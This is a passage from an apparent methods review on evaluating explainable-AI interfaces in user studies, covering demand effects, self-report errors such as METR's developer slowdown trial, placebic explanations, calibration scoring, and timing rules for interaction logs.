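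In a second survey, the researchers asked 98 undergraduates what might explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, some respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. One thought that students feared expulsion. These answers cover all three motives that Bursztyn and colleagues list.

The gap of 30 percentage points does not measure how many students hid their use, because nobody checked what they did. Students may also overestimate their peers' use, since they see ChatGPT open on other people's screens and constantly hear about it. Research on student drinking has found the same kind of overestimate. The wording may matter too. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share who believed that "the average student" uses AI. If 60% of students use it, the average student arguably does, so even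 an honest and well-informed group could all agree with that statement.

Evidence from Vietnam supports the same conclusion without relying on guesses about peers. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, asked undergraduates about cheating with AI both directly and through a list experiment, a technique that hides individual answers. The list experiment gave an estimate almost three times as high as direct questioning did. Admitting to cheating is much more serious than admitting to ordinary AI use, so the ratio probably does not apply to a study of AI advice at work.

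Workers also conceal their use of AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) found that they worried about colleagues judging them for it. But the socially desirable answer depends on the audience. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent worked for a company that encourages AI use, and others would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they used AI. One lecturer preferred not to mention a failed attempt to use AI because some colleagues were too enthusiastic about the technology to accept criticism.

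Social desirability can lead people to overstate some answers and understate others in the same questionnaire. A code reviewer might overstate how useful version B's explanations were, to please the researcher, and understate how often they accepted a verdict without checking, to look diligent. The results would then suggest that people like the tool and use it carefully, even if neither were true. At a company that rewards AI use, the same reviewer might instead exaggerate how often they follow the AI's advice.

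### How a shared bias inflates correlations

Bias also affects the relationships between ratings, since a general tendency to rate things generously can make even unrelated attitudes appear to correlate. In a simple case, this tendency accounts for a share s of the variation in both ratings and is unrelated to the attitudes themselves. Leaving out random error, the correlation is then:

observed r = s + (1 − s) × true r

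When s = 0.2, two unrelated attitudes show a correlation of 0.2, and a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.44. Shared bias strengthens correlations in this way, but random error weakens them (see the previous section), so a researcher cannot tell from a single coefficient which has had more effect.

The survey in Rehman (2026), *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, is open to this problem. Each of 342 AI users in South Korea chose a system they knew and answered one online questionnaire about it. The questionnaire had 24 items, three on each of eight topics, all rated on the same five-point agreement scale. Agreeing with an item never meant giving a less favourable answer. The topics included trust, reliance and "trust calibration", which here meant people's own belief that their trust matched the system's performance.

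Self-judged calibration correlated with trust at 0.63 and with self-reported reliance at 0.60. One of the calibration items, "I rely on the system appropriately", mentions reliance and so overlaps with the reliance scale, as Rehman acknowledges. Anyone who wants to appear sensible would also find it easy to agree with.

The lowest correlation in the survey, 0.12 between knowledge of AI and reliance on it, gives a rough limit on how much a general habit of agreeing could explain. If the true relationship between those two is not negative, the formula implies that s is at most about 0.12. Removing a shared bias of that size lowers the correlation between calibration and reliance from 0.60 to about 0.55, and the correlation between trust and reliance from 0.42 to 0.34. A habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

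This estimate does not cover a bias that affects only some topics. For example, people who are enthusiastic about their chosen system may rate their trust, calibration and reliance generously, but rate their knowledge of AI no differently from anyone else. Rehman ran a statistical check and found no sign of a serious shared bias, but still warns that the correlations may be inflated.

### Evidence that the bias is often small

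Other experiments suggest that the effects in Bangalore are far from typical of online research. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political-science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even offering money for answers that matched those expectations did not reliably change them.

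Using a screen instead of paper also seems to make little difference to social desirability. In *Social Desirability Is the Same in Offline, Online, and Paper Surveys*, Dodou and de Winter (2014) pooled 51 studies and found almost no difference in social desirability scores between computer and paper questionnaires. Speaking to another person has more effect. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned people to a telephone or web survey and checked their answers against the electoral register. On the telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web.

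Older research suggested that people may be polite to the computer itself. In Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), people who had worked with a computer evaluated it more favourably when that same computer asked the questions than when they answered on another computer or on paper. This would be a problem for any study that builds its questionnaire into the explanation interface. But Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, repeated the experiment with present-day users and did not find the effect. Heyselaar suggests that it may occur only with technology that is still new to people, so the result does not settle whether users are polite to a chatbot that asks them to rate its explanations.

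These findings are compatible with those of Dell and colleagues. Their interviewer stood in front of the participant and claimed one of the products, and the two videos were identical, so participants had no real difference to judge. Mummolo and Peterson's participants answered alone and online, and were not judging anyone's invention. A study of anonymous crowd workers is more like Mummolo and Peterson's, while a study in which the developer of an explanation interface sits next to colleagues and asks what they think of it is more like Dell and colleagues'.

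### What the remedies can achieve

Hiding who built the tool has the clearest experimental support. When Dell and colleagues removed the phrases that tied the worse video to a foreign interviewer, the number of drivers who preferred it fell from 27 of 50 to 4 of 50. In the code-review study, someone outside the development team could run the sessions and describe A and B as two versions of a review tool, without saying "our". This takes little effort and has no obvious disadvantage, though participants may still guess which version the researchers favour.

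Ma and colleagues' results are a reason to use neutral labels such as "version A", because names such as "new", "improved" and "explainable" give participants a reason to expect something better. But neutral labels don't hide which version has explanations. To control for that, a study needs a third version with something that looks like an explanation but carries no information. Lai and Tan used random highlighting in this way when measuring accuracy and reliance. If ratings rise as much with uninformative text as with real explanations, the content of the explanations is not the cause.

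The evidence for promising anonymity is weaker and less consistent. Bursztyn and colleagues report that people admit to drug use and tax evasion more readily when promised anonymity. They also warn that overemphasizing anonymity can signal that a question is sensitive and make people more guarded. Anonymity does not stop people from flattering themselves, and the Chicago students showed a large gap even though their survey was already anonymous. It is probably best to state briefly and accurately who will see the answers. If managers will not see individual ratings, employees in a workplace study need to know that before they start.

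Balanced items correct for acquiescence. Suppose a reviewer's habit of agreeing adds 0.5 to every answer, and a trust scale has three items such as "I can depend on the adviser" and three such as "I am wary of the adviser". The researcher reverses the scores of the second group before averaging, so the habit raises three scores by 0.5 and lowers the other three by 0.5, leaving the average unchanged. If all six items were positive, the average would be 0.5 too high.

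Balancing does not counter the wish to please, because someone who wants to praise the adviser will agree with the positive items and disagree with the negative ones. It also assumes that wariness is the opposite of trust. The earlier finding that a popular questionnaire measures trust and distrust as two separate things suggests that this is not always true, so researchers should look at the two groups of items separately before combining them.

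Forgiving wording is meant to make an unflattering answer easier to give. For example, a question about checking could begin "Reviewers differ in how often they check a verdict before accepting it". Bursztyn and colleagues call the evidence for this technique mixed and note that a preamble that presents carelessness as normal can create its own demand effect. They recommend keeping the preamble under 25 words and free of moral language.

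One of the two main forms of indirect question asks people about others, as Ling, Kale and Imas did. People risk less by answering honestly, but they are guessing about others instead of reporting on themselves. In the code-review study, each reviewer works alone and has no basis for estimating how often the other 39 skipped the explanations.

The other form is the list experiment. A random half of the participants see a few harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I accepted a verdict without reading the code". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, the difference of 0.5 gives an estimate that the sensitive statement is true of 50% of participants, and nobody has revealed their own answer.

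List experiments usually yield more admissions than direct questions, but some of those admissions may be false. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared list experiments with individual records, and the list experiment was less accurate in both. In one study, on tax evasion by firms in Uganda, about 18% of the firms that reported evasion with the list had not evaded tax, compared with 5% of those that reported it when asked directly. The list task had apparently confused people. Nguyen and Goto's threefold difference has not been checked against individual records.

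List experiments also need far more participants than most user studies have. With 40 reviewers, 20 for each list, and counts that vary by about one statement from person to person, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 62 percentage points. Asking all 40 directly would give a margin of about 15 points. A list experiment would need roughly 640 reviewers to match that precision.

Researchers use social desirability scales to try to identify the people most prone to flattering answers. The scales contain statements that sound virtuous but are rarely true without exception. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from the Marlowe-Crowne scale: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Researchers then check whether high scorers also give higher trust ratings.

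Social desirability scales are of limited use in a comparison of explanation interfaces. They treat the bias as a stable trait, but later research has found that question wording, the survey method and the interviewer also affect it. In a within-subjects study, a trait that raises a person's ratings of both versions equally cancels out. The scales are also not designed to detect a wish to please a particular researcher. A high score may also be truthful, since some people do admit their mistakes.

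The last remedy is to estimate the bias rather than remove it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tell some participants that the researchers expect high answers and others that they expect low ones. If these instructions are at least as strong as the cues already in the study, and nobody does the opposite of what they suggest, the result without any cues lies between the results of the two groups.

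For code review, this would take four groups, one for each combination of version and instruction. Suppose version A scores 3.2 with the "low" instruction and 3.3 with the "high" one, and version B scores 3.5 and 3.7. The smallest plausible advantage for version B is its low score minus A's high score, 3.5 − 3.3 = 0.2. The largest is 3.7 − 3.2 = 0.5. In this example, the explanations raise ratings even under the least favourable assumption about demand.

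Across 11 standard tasks, most of them from economics, De Quidt and colleagues found that mild hints in opposite directions moved the average answers about 0.13 standard deviations apart. Open requests to do the researchers a favour moved them about 0.6 apart. The method is informative, but a study needs more than 900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.13, so most research teams will have to use estimates of demand effects from other studies.

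### A case: how much of a rise in trust could be demand?

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, offer a good test of what borrowed estimates can do. They showed 128 online participants seven visualisations that explain an AI model's output, such as a heatmap of a suspected defect on a circuit board. Each participant saw all seven twice, once on their own and once with a text, written by a language model, that explained how to read the visualisation. Half the participants saw the texts the first time and half the second. After each visualisation, they rated their understanding of the model and their trust in its prediction, each on a single item from 1 to 5.

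Average trust was 3.76 without the texts and 4.01 with them. The estimated effect was 0.26 points, just over a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation of about 0.93.

This effect is about twice the 0.13 gap that mild hints produced. If demand raised the ratings with the texts and lowered those without them, widening the gap by the full 0.13, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, or roughly half the effect. A demand effect of 0.6, the size that open requests produced, would more than account for the whole rise. Truss and colleagues made no such request, so 0.13 is the more reasonable comparison, but participants saw both versions and could easily work out what the study was about.

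The comparison is less reassuring if we count people instead of points. Trust was higher with the texts for 72 participants, lower for 26 and unchanged for 30. Increases outnumbered decreases by 2.8 to 1, close to the 2.5 to 1 by which people in Bangalore preferred the interviewer's phone when both phones showed the same video. Many of the changes were also small, with a median of 0.14 points, equivalent to rating one of the seven visualisations one point higher.

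The order in which participants saw the two versions gives some evidence from within the study. On the first pass, they had no other version to compare with. The second-pass averages in this table are derived from the overall and first-pass averages, which is possible because the two groups were the same size.

| Average trust (1–5) | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 3.83 | 3.69 |
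| With the text | 3.92 | 4.10 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Most of the effect comes from the second pass, when participants knew what had changed. This could be because they noticed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly, or because they could judge the texts properly only after trying to manage without them. The first-pass estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.32), so it is compatible with both no effect and the full effect of 0.26. Among the 75 participants who passed all the attention checks, the first-pass difference was 0.28, just short of statistical significance. Ratings of understanding rose by about 0.35 in both the first pass and the full analysis, so they depended less on seeing both versions.

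Two other findings do little to rule out a demand effect. An earlier run of the study, with 63 people and texts from an older model, found a rise in trust of 0.30. But it used the same design and questionnaire, so a demand effect would have recurred as readily as a real one. Truss and colleagues also found that people whose ratings of understanding rose tended to show a rise in trust, and they interpret this as evidence that explanations raise trust by increasing understanding. But people who wanted to be encouraging would have raised both ratings, which would produce the same correlation.

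Neither comparison can show how much demand there was in this study, because nobody measured it. The estimates of 0.13 and 0.6 come mostly from economic tasks such as sharing money, and a standard deviation of money shared is not equivalent to a standard deviation of trust ratings. The Bangalore figure comes from a single choice made in front of an interviewer. Effects of similar size can also have different causes. To measure demand, researchers could repeat the study with each participant seeing only one version, add a group that reads an uninformative text of the same length, and tell random subgroups to expect higher or lower ratings.

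## Asking people to judge their own speed and understanding

People can give wrong answers about themselves even when they aren't trying to please anyone. A self-perception error is an honest but wrong judgement of one's own speed, understanding, accuracy or behaviour. Anonymity and neutral labels do little to prevent it, because a code reviewer who mistakenly believes that the explanations saved time will say so with or without them.

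### Why honest answers can be wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory about what usually causes such choices.

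They accepted that people know a good deal about what they feel and what they are paying attention to, so a code reviewer can probably say whether version B was pleasant to use. The sample item on efficiency from the first section, "The explanations helped me decide faster", is harder to answer because the answer depends on what would have happened without the explanations, which the reviewer never saw.

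The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. A reviewer who has just accepted ten of an adviser's twelve verdicts may conclude that they trust it. If the trust questionnaire comes after the decisions, trust and reliance may therefore correlate partly because reliance raised the trust ratings.

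People also tend to think they understand things better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Explanation interfaces could easily produce it, since users read explanations but rarely have to give any.

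### Developers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that allows a direct comparison between felt and measured speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

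Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

These measured times were also self-reported, as the developers noted how long they worked on each task. Becker and colleagues checked the reports against screen recordings, which most developers made. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the reported times, so errors in the reports did not noticeably distort the comparison between working with and without AI. Some individual reports may still have been quite inaccurate. For a separate analysis of how developers spent their time, the researchers discarded any recording whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%.

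The developers could therefore report fairly well how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how AI had affected that time. They could also tell long tasks from short ones in advance: their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. But to judge the effect of AI, they had to compare the time each task took with the time it would have taken in the other condition, which they never experienced for that task.

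The developers may have filled that gap with what they already expected, since their estimate barely changed between the start and the end of the study. Outside experts, who did none of the tasks, were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output or idling. One said working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. The trial cannot show which explanation is right.

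Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the trial's public data and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the times are averaged. The slowdown was 34% without an adjustment for the slightly harder tasks that happened to fall in the AI group. AI could have saved time on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. A developer may therefore correctly remember AI saving hours on one task but misjudge its average effect.

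The trial tested tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects that the developers knew well. It is therefore not evidence that current AI slows people down. METR (2026) later thought it likely that newer tools speed developers up, although its follow-up experiment was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer of two models reached the same result about 1.8 times as fast as people using the older one. The important finding for user studies is the gap of 39 percentage points between how AI affected the developers' speed and how they believed it did. A similar gap could occur with a tool that does save time.

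### Large gains in surveys

Surveys of AI users produce much larger figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

Even an accurate answer about speed can be misleading, because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The whole week's output would then have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic can correctly report working 3.9 times as fast. But the website may be worth little, and the academic would probably never have built it by hand. Field studies in which people choose their own tasks are open to this problem.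 The code-review study avoids it because reviewers decide 12 cases with each version.

METR doubts the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public output from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

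METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. But they may instead have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

The survey included some consistency checks. For example, someone who says they would have needed two months without AI to match last month's output should also say that half of that output's value came from AI. Answers to these two kinds of question differed noticeably, although the measures of value correlated moderately. METR removed only 10 of 359 respondents for poor-quality answers. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the survey had no record of people's work to check them against.

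### Estimates of time and use compared with logs

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies...*, pooled 106 correlations from studies that collected both questionnaires and logs, mostly of phone use. For 66 of these, people estimated how long or how often they used a device or service. Their estimates correlated with the logs at r = 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so the two shared about 14% of their variance. The other 40 correlations compared logs with questionnaires about problematic use, such as feeling unable to put the phone down, and averaged 0.25.

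The correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged use is more concerning than a weak correlation between trust and reliance, because both measures were supposed to capture the same behaviour. Some of the mismatch may come from the logs, which can count an app running in the background as active use, but Parry and colleagues still consider logs more trustworthy than memory.

The errors went in both directions. In 49 comparisons of average estimates with average logged use, the estimate was more than 5% too high in 23, more than 5% too low in 23, and within 5% in 3. Researchers therefore cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

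People's estimates can correlate highly with logs and still be inaccurate. In one study of 45 people, estimates of time spent using a service correlated with logs at 0.87, but people estimated 73 minutes on average and the log showed 4. Estimates like these could rank participants, but they would be useless for calculating how many minutes an explanation interface saves.

Parry and colleagues point out that people find it especially hard to recall behaviour that is frequent, brief and mixed in with other activities. The developers in METR's trial had an easier job, since they noted how long one defined task had taken after finishing it. Asking "How often did you read the explanations?" is more like asking about phone use, because a code reviewer may glance at dozens of explanations for a few seconds each and have no clear memory of any of them.

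### When an empty explanation is just as satisfying

Understanding can't be timed the way speed can, so researchers need another way to check what people say about it. One way is to compare real explanations with what researchers call placebic explanations, the uninformative texts suggested as a control in the previous section.

The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if they gave no reason, 94% if they said they were in a hurry, and 93% if they said only that they had to make copies. When the person had more copies to make, this empty reason had no effect. People seem to consider the content of a reason more carefully when more is at stake.

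In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested placebic explanations on 189 people in the United States, recruited online and divided into three groups of 63. Participants saw each person's current age, lifespan, marital status and basic pension amount, then chose the age at which that person should start claiming a Social Security pension to get the most money over their lifetime. Few participants knew much about the subject.

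Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. One group got nothing else. A second group also got a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third got an informative explanation ("actionable" in the paper), for example that the person would live a long time and so should claim later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups were then tested on ten new scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy. The table gives the average error in the chosen age, in years.

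| Explanation | Error in practice | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had seen informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had seen placebic ones (p = .0025). The evidence that informative explanations were better than none is weaker, because the difference of 0.35 years was not statistically significant (p = .073). The bonus payments did differ significantly between these two groups (p = .036), but they were based on the same answers. The bonus fell by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error, so all errors of four years or more earned nothing. Whether informative explanations were significantly better than none therefore depends on how the researcher scores the answers.

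After the test, participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. The two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. Shymanski and colleagues tested whether the groups' averages were within half a point of each other, and the result was just significant (p = .048). This is stronger evidence of similarity than finding no significant difference.

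The study did not establish equivalence for the other two ratings. Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the equivalence test was not significant either (p = .253). For ratings of how much the explanations had helped people understand, the data were compatible with both no difference and a modest advantage for the informative explanations. The finding that the two kinds of explanation were equally satisfying therefore applies only to satisfaction with the agent, and two of the three statements used to measure that were about enjoyment.

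More specific ratings seem to match performance better. Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to test error (r = −0.07), but people who thought the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.39), as did people who found the explanations helpful (r = −0.32). However, participants gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every choice. Someone who had just earned a good bonus had reason to think the practice had worked, so the correlations do not show that people can sense how much they have learned.

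Other experiments with placebic explanations have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues describe one in which placebic explanations from a system that recommends healthy food raised trust as much as real ones. In another, placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had written them. In a third, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps affected users' confidence differently. Researchers therefore cannot assume that people will notice when an explanation is empty, though they sometimes do.

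### Feeling more certain without being more accurate

Satisfaction is only an indirect sign of understanding, but asking people directly how well they understand an AI system has problems too. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people without technical training explanations of a model's individual predictions and asked how well they understood the model as a whole. People rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. Rozenblit and Keil found a similar drop when they asked people to explain how things like zips and toilets work. The drop suggests that people did not base their first rating on an attempt to use their knowledge. It does not prove that the first rating was too high, since a hard test can also shake the confidence of someone who understands the system well.

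Confidence can also rise when people are wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of an AI agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps for users to review. In an early study with 12 people, users working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

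The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, also with 12 people, participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with the new interface, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, however, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed errors with the old interface (0.85). These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants.

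Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A sensible-looking list of steps can apparently reassure people even when one step went wrong. If the researchers had asked only about speed and confidence, the new interface would have looked better on both, and they would have missed that people were hardly any better at judging the answers.

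People also overestimate how well they do when AI helps them. For *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately, so recruiting experienced users may not solve the problem.

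### What to ask instead

Questions about specific, recent episodes rely less on memory. In the code-review study, "How many minutes did you spend on the case you have just finished?" is better than "Did version B make you faster?" because reviewers report only what happened and the researcher compares the versions. METR's trial supports this approach, because the developers' times for individual tasks showed the slowdown that their overall estimate missed. Similarly, a reviewer can say more reliably whether they read the last explanation than how often they read explanations in general, although asking after every case would probably make them read more.

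A question about the overall effect of AI needs a precise comparison. "How much faster are you with AI?" could refer to the tasks people do now or to those they would have done without it. METR recommends defining the quantity carefully and also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be better placed to judge. That could help in a company-wide survey, but a manager can't judge a few minutes spent on one code change any better than the reviewer can.

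When researchers want a judgement, they can ask for one they can score. After each version, reviewers could estimate how many of their 12 decisions were correct. A reviewer who says ten but got eight right has overestimated by two. This takes one question, and the researchers already have the correct answers.

Asking for a probability after each decision gives more detail. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is (1 − p)² for a correct decision and p² for a wrong one, where p is the reviewer's stated probability that the decision is correct. Lower scores are better. A wrong decision made with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one made with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Reviewers get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A reviewer who believes the chance of being right is 70% can expect 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming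 to be certain.

The Brier score combines accuracy with how well people judge their own accuracy, so it helps to also compare average confidence with the share of correct decisions. If reviewers are right 70% of the time with both versions, but their average confidence is 70% with version A and 85% with version B, the explanations have made them overconfident by 15 percentage points. A rating scale for confidence would show only that reviewers felt surer with version B, which could look like a benefit.

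A short test can replace the rating of understanding. Reviewers could see eight new code changes without any advice and predict the adviser's verdict on each. Guessing would give four correct answers on average. Reviewers can also learn from the verdicts alone, as the group without explanations in the pension study did, so the score with version B is hard to interpret without one for version A. Because each reviewer uses both versions, what they learn from the first carries over to the second, so the fairest comparison is between reviewers who have so far used only A and those who have used only B.

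Researchers who still want a rating of understanding can ask for it before and after the test, but should not reveal the scores until after the second rating. Participants who have seen their scores may simply rate how well they did.

A comprehension test does not show whether people make better decisions. In the experiments on the fat content of food, explanations that listed ingredients and explanations that showed similar plates were equally useful for predicting the AI's answers, but they were not equally useful for catching its mistakes.

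## Logging time on task and use of the explanation

With an interaction log, participants don't have to remember how long a case took or whether they read the explanation. But the software records only timestamped events, such as a click at 10:42:07, and researchers have to work out durations and counts from them. The rules they use for this can change a study's results.

### From events to time on task

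In the code-review study, the software should record when it shows a case and when the reviewer opens or closes the explanation, switches to another window or returns to the study window, chooses or changes an answer, and submits it. Each entry needs a time stamp and codes for the reviewer, the case and the version. The table shows an invented log of one case with version B.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
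| 0 | Case and advice shown |
| 12 | Explanation opened |
| 27 | Explanation closed |
| 29 | Answer chosen: approve |
| 31 | Window out of focus |
| 271 | Window back in focus |
| 280 | Explanation opened |
| 286 | Explanation closed |
| 298 | Answer changed to reject |
| 305 | Answer submitted |

To calculate time on task, researchers need to decide when the clock starts, when it stops and how to treat idle periods. Here the clock could start when the whole case is visible, so that a slow connection doesn't add to the reviewer's time, and stop when they submit the answer. That gives 305 seconds. Treating all the time that the window was out of focus as idle would subtract 240 seconds and leave 65.

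Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) state their timing rules clearly in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They asked online workers to use sets of if-then rules that supposedly explained how an AI system chose meals or medicines for aliens, a subject on which nobody could have prior knowledge. They timed each response from when the question appeared until the participant pressed the submit button. They excluded six people who took more than five minutes on a single question, assuming they had been distracted. They also subtracted each person's average time, so that differences in reading speed would not distort the comparison.

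Lage and colleagues analysed the times of correct answers only. This excludes quick wrong guesses, but it also excludes wrong answers from people who spent two minutes on a confusing explanation. A study that uses this rule should report the times of wrong answers separately.

Window focus does not reliably show whether a code reviewer is working. A reviewer may switch windows to run the code, or look at a phone while the study window stays in focus. *Does Time-on-task Estimation Matter?* (Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point about students, who may leave a learning platform to read a printed text. One solution is to put everything reviewers need inside the study window. Another is to count reviewers as idle only after a certain time without mouse or keyboard activity, but they may be reading during that time.

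The best way to set such a limit is to watch some people work and compare the log with what they do. Kovanović and colleagues describe a study of tutoring software that used classroom observations this way and found that an 80-second cut-off best detected students who had stopped working. That limit would be too short for code review if a careful reader needs two minutes for a long change.

Some gaps in a log are impossible to repair afterwards. Moodle, the learning platform that Kovanović and colleagues studied, recorded when a student submitted a forum message but not when they started writing it, so nobody could separate writing time from the reading time before it. It also recorded no end time for a student's last activity if they closed the browser. An explanation interface that records openings but not closings creates the same problem.

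### How a timing rule can reverse a result

Suppose a small pilot study records five times for each version. The cases take 55, 60, 62, 68 and 80 seconds with version A, and 40, 45, 50, 60 and 305 seconds with version B. The 305-second case is the one in the log above. The table shows which version looks faster under different rules.

| Rule and statistic | Version A | Version B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
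| Raw times, mean | 65 | 100 | A |
| Raw times, geometric mean | 64.5 | 69.7 | A |
| Raw times, median | 62 | 50 | B |
| Each time capped at 180 seconds, mean | 65 | 75 | A |
| Each time capped at 120 seconds, mean | 65 | 63 | B |
| Idle time subtracted, mean | 65 | 52 | B |

The mean reflects the total time a team would spend on its cases, so one long interruption has a large effect on it. The median is the middle value and describes a typical case. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five times. It suits percentage comparisons, and long times affect it less than they affect the mean, but in this example the interruption still makes version B look slower.

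For most purposes, the mean of 52 seconds is the best estimate of how long people worked on a case with version B. But the design can also cause idle time. If reviewers leave the window more often with version B than with version A, the explanations may be tiring them or leading them to ask a colleague for help. Subtracting the idle time would then hide a drawback of version B, so it helps to report the idle time for each version.

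Kovanović and colleagues found equally large effects in real data. They applied each of 15 rules to the logs of 81 students on an online master's course to calculate the time spent on five activities, such as viewing assignments and posting messages. Some rules left long gaps as they were, some capped them at 10, 30 or 60 minutes, and some replaced them with the student's average time for that activity. The researchers then tested how well the times predicted grades and one other measure of performance.

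With raw times, the five activities accounted for 6% of the variation in final grades. This rose to 28% when the researchers replaced every time over ten minutes, and the time for the last activity of each session, with the student's average. For one assignment, the times significantly predicted grades under only 3 of the 15 rules. The choice of rule could also change the direction of a relationship. Students who spent longer on the course materials had slightly, but not significantly, better final grades with a 30-minute cap, and significantly worse ones with the rule that gave 28%.

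The choice of rule mattered less in nine courses that combined online and classroom teaching. The share of variation explained differed by about 5 percentage points between the best and worst rules, compared with 15 points in the online course. The analysis of these nine courses also included counts that don't depend on any timing rule, such as the number of assignments a student had uploaded.

Kovanović and colleagues could not establish which rule was most accurate because nobody had observed the students. The rule that best predicts grades may not be the most accurate measure of time. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming*, which uses keystroke logs from a programming course, adds that studies might contradict one another partly because they measure time differently.

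Researchers who try several timing rules before choosing one may pick the rule that favours their own design, even without meaning to. Before they see any times from the main study, they should write down when timing starts and ends, how they will treat idle time, and which summary statistic they will use. They can still report results under other rules as a check, and readers need to know if a design is faster under one reasonable rule and slower under another.

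### What a longer or shorter time means

Even an accurate time is ambiguous. If reviewers are faster with version B, the explanations may have shown them what to check, or may have looked so convincing that they stopped checking. If reviewers are slower, they may be thinking carefully about the explanations or struggling to understand them. Zhang and colleagues report that task time, accuracy and interaction time are common measures in this field. These measures are easier to interpret together.

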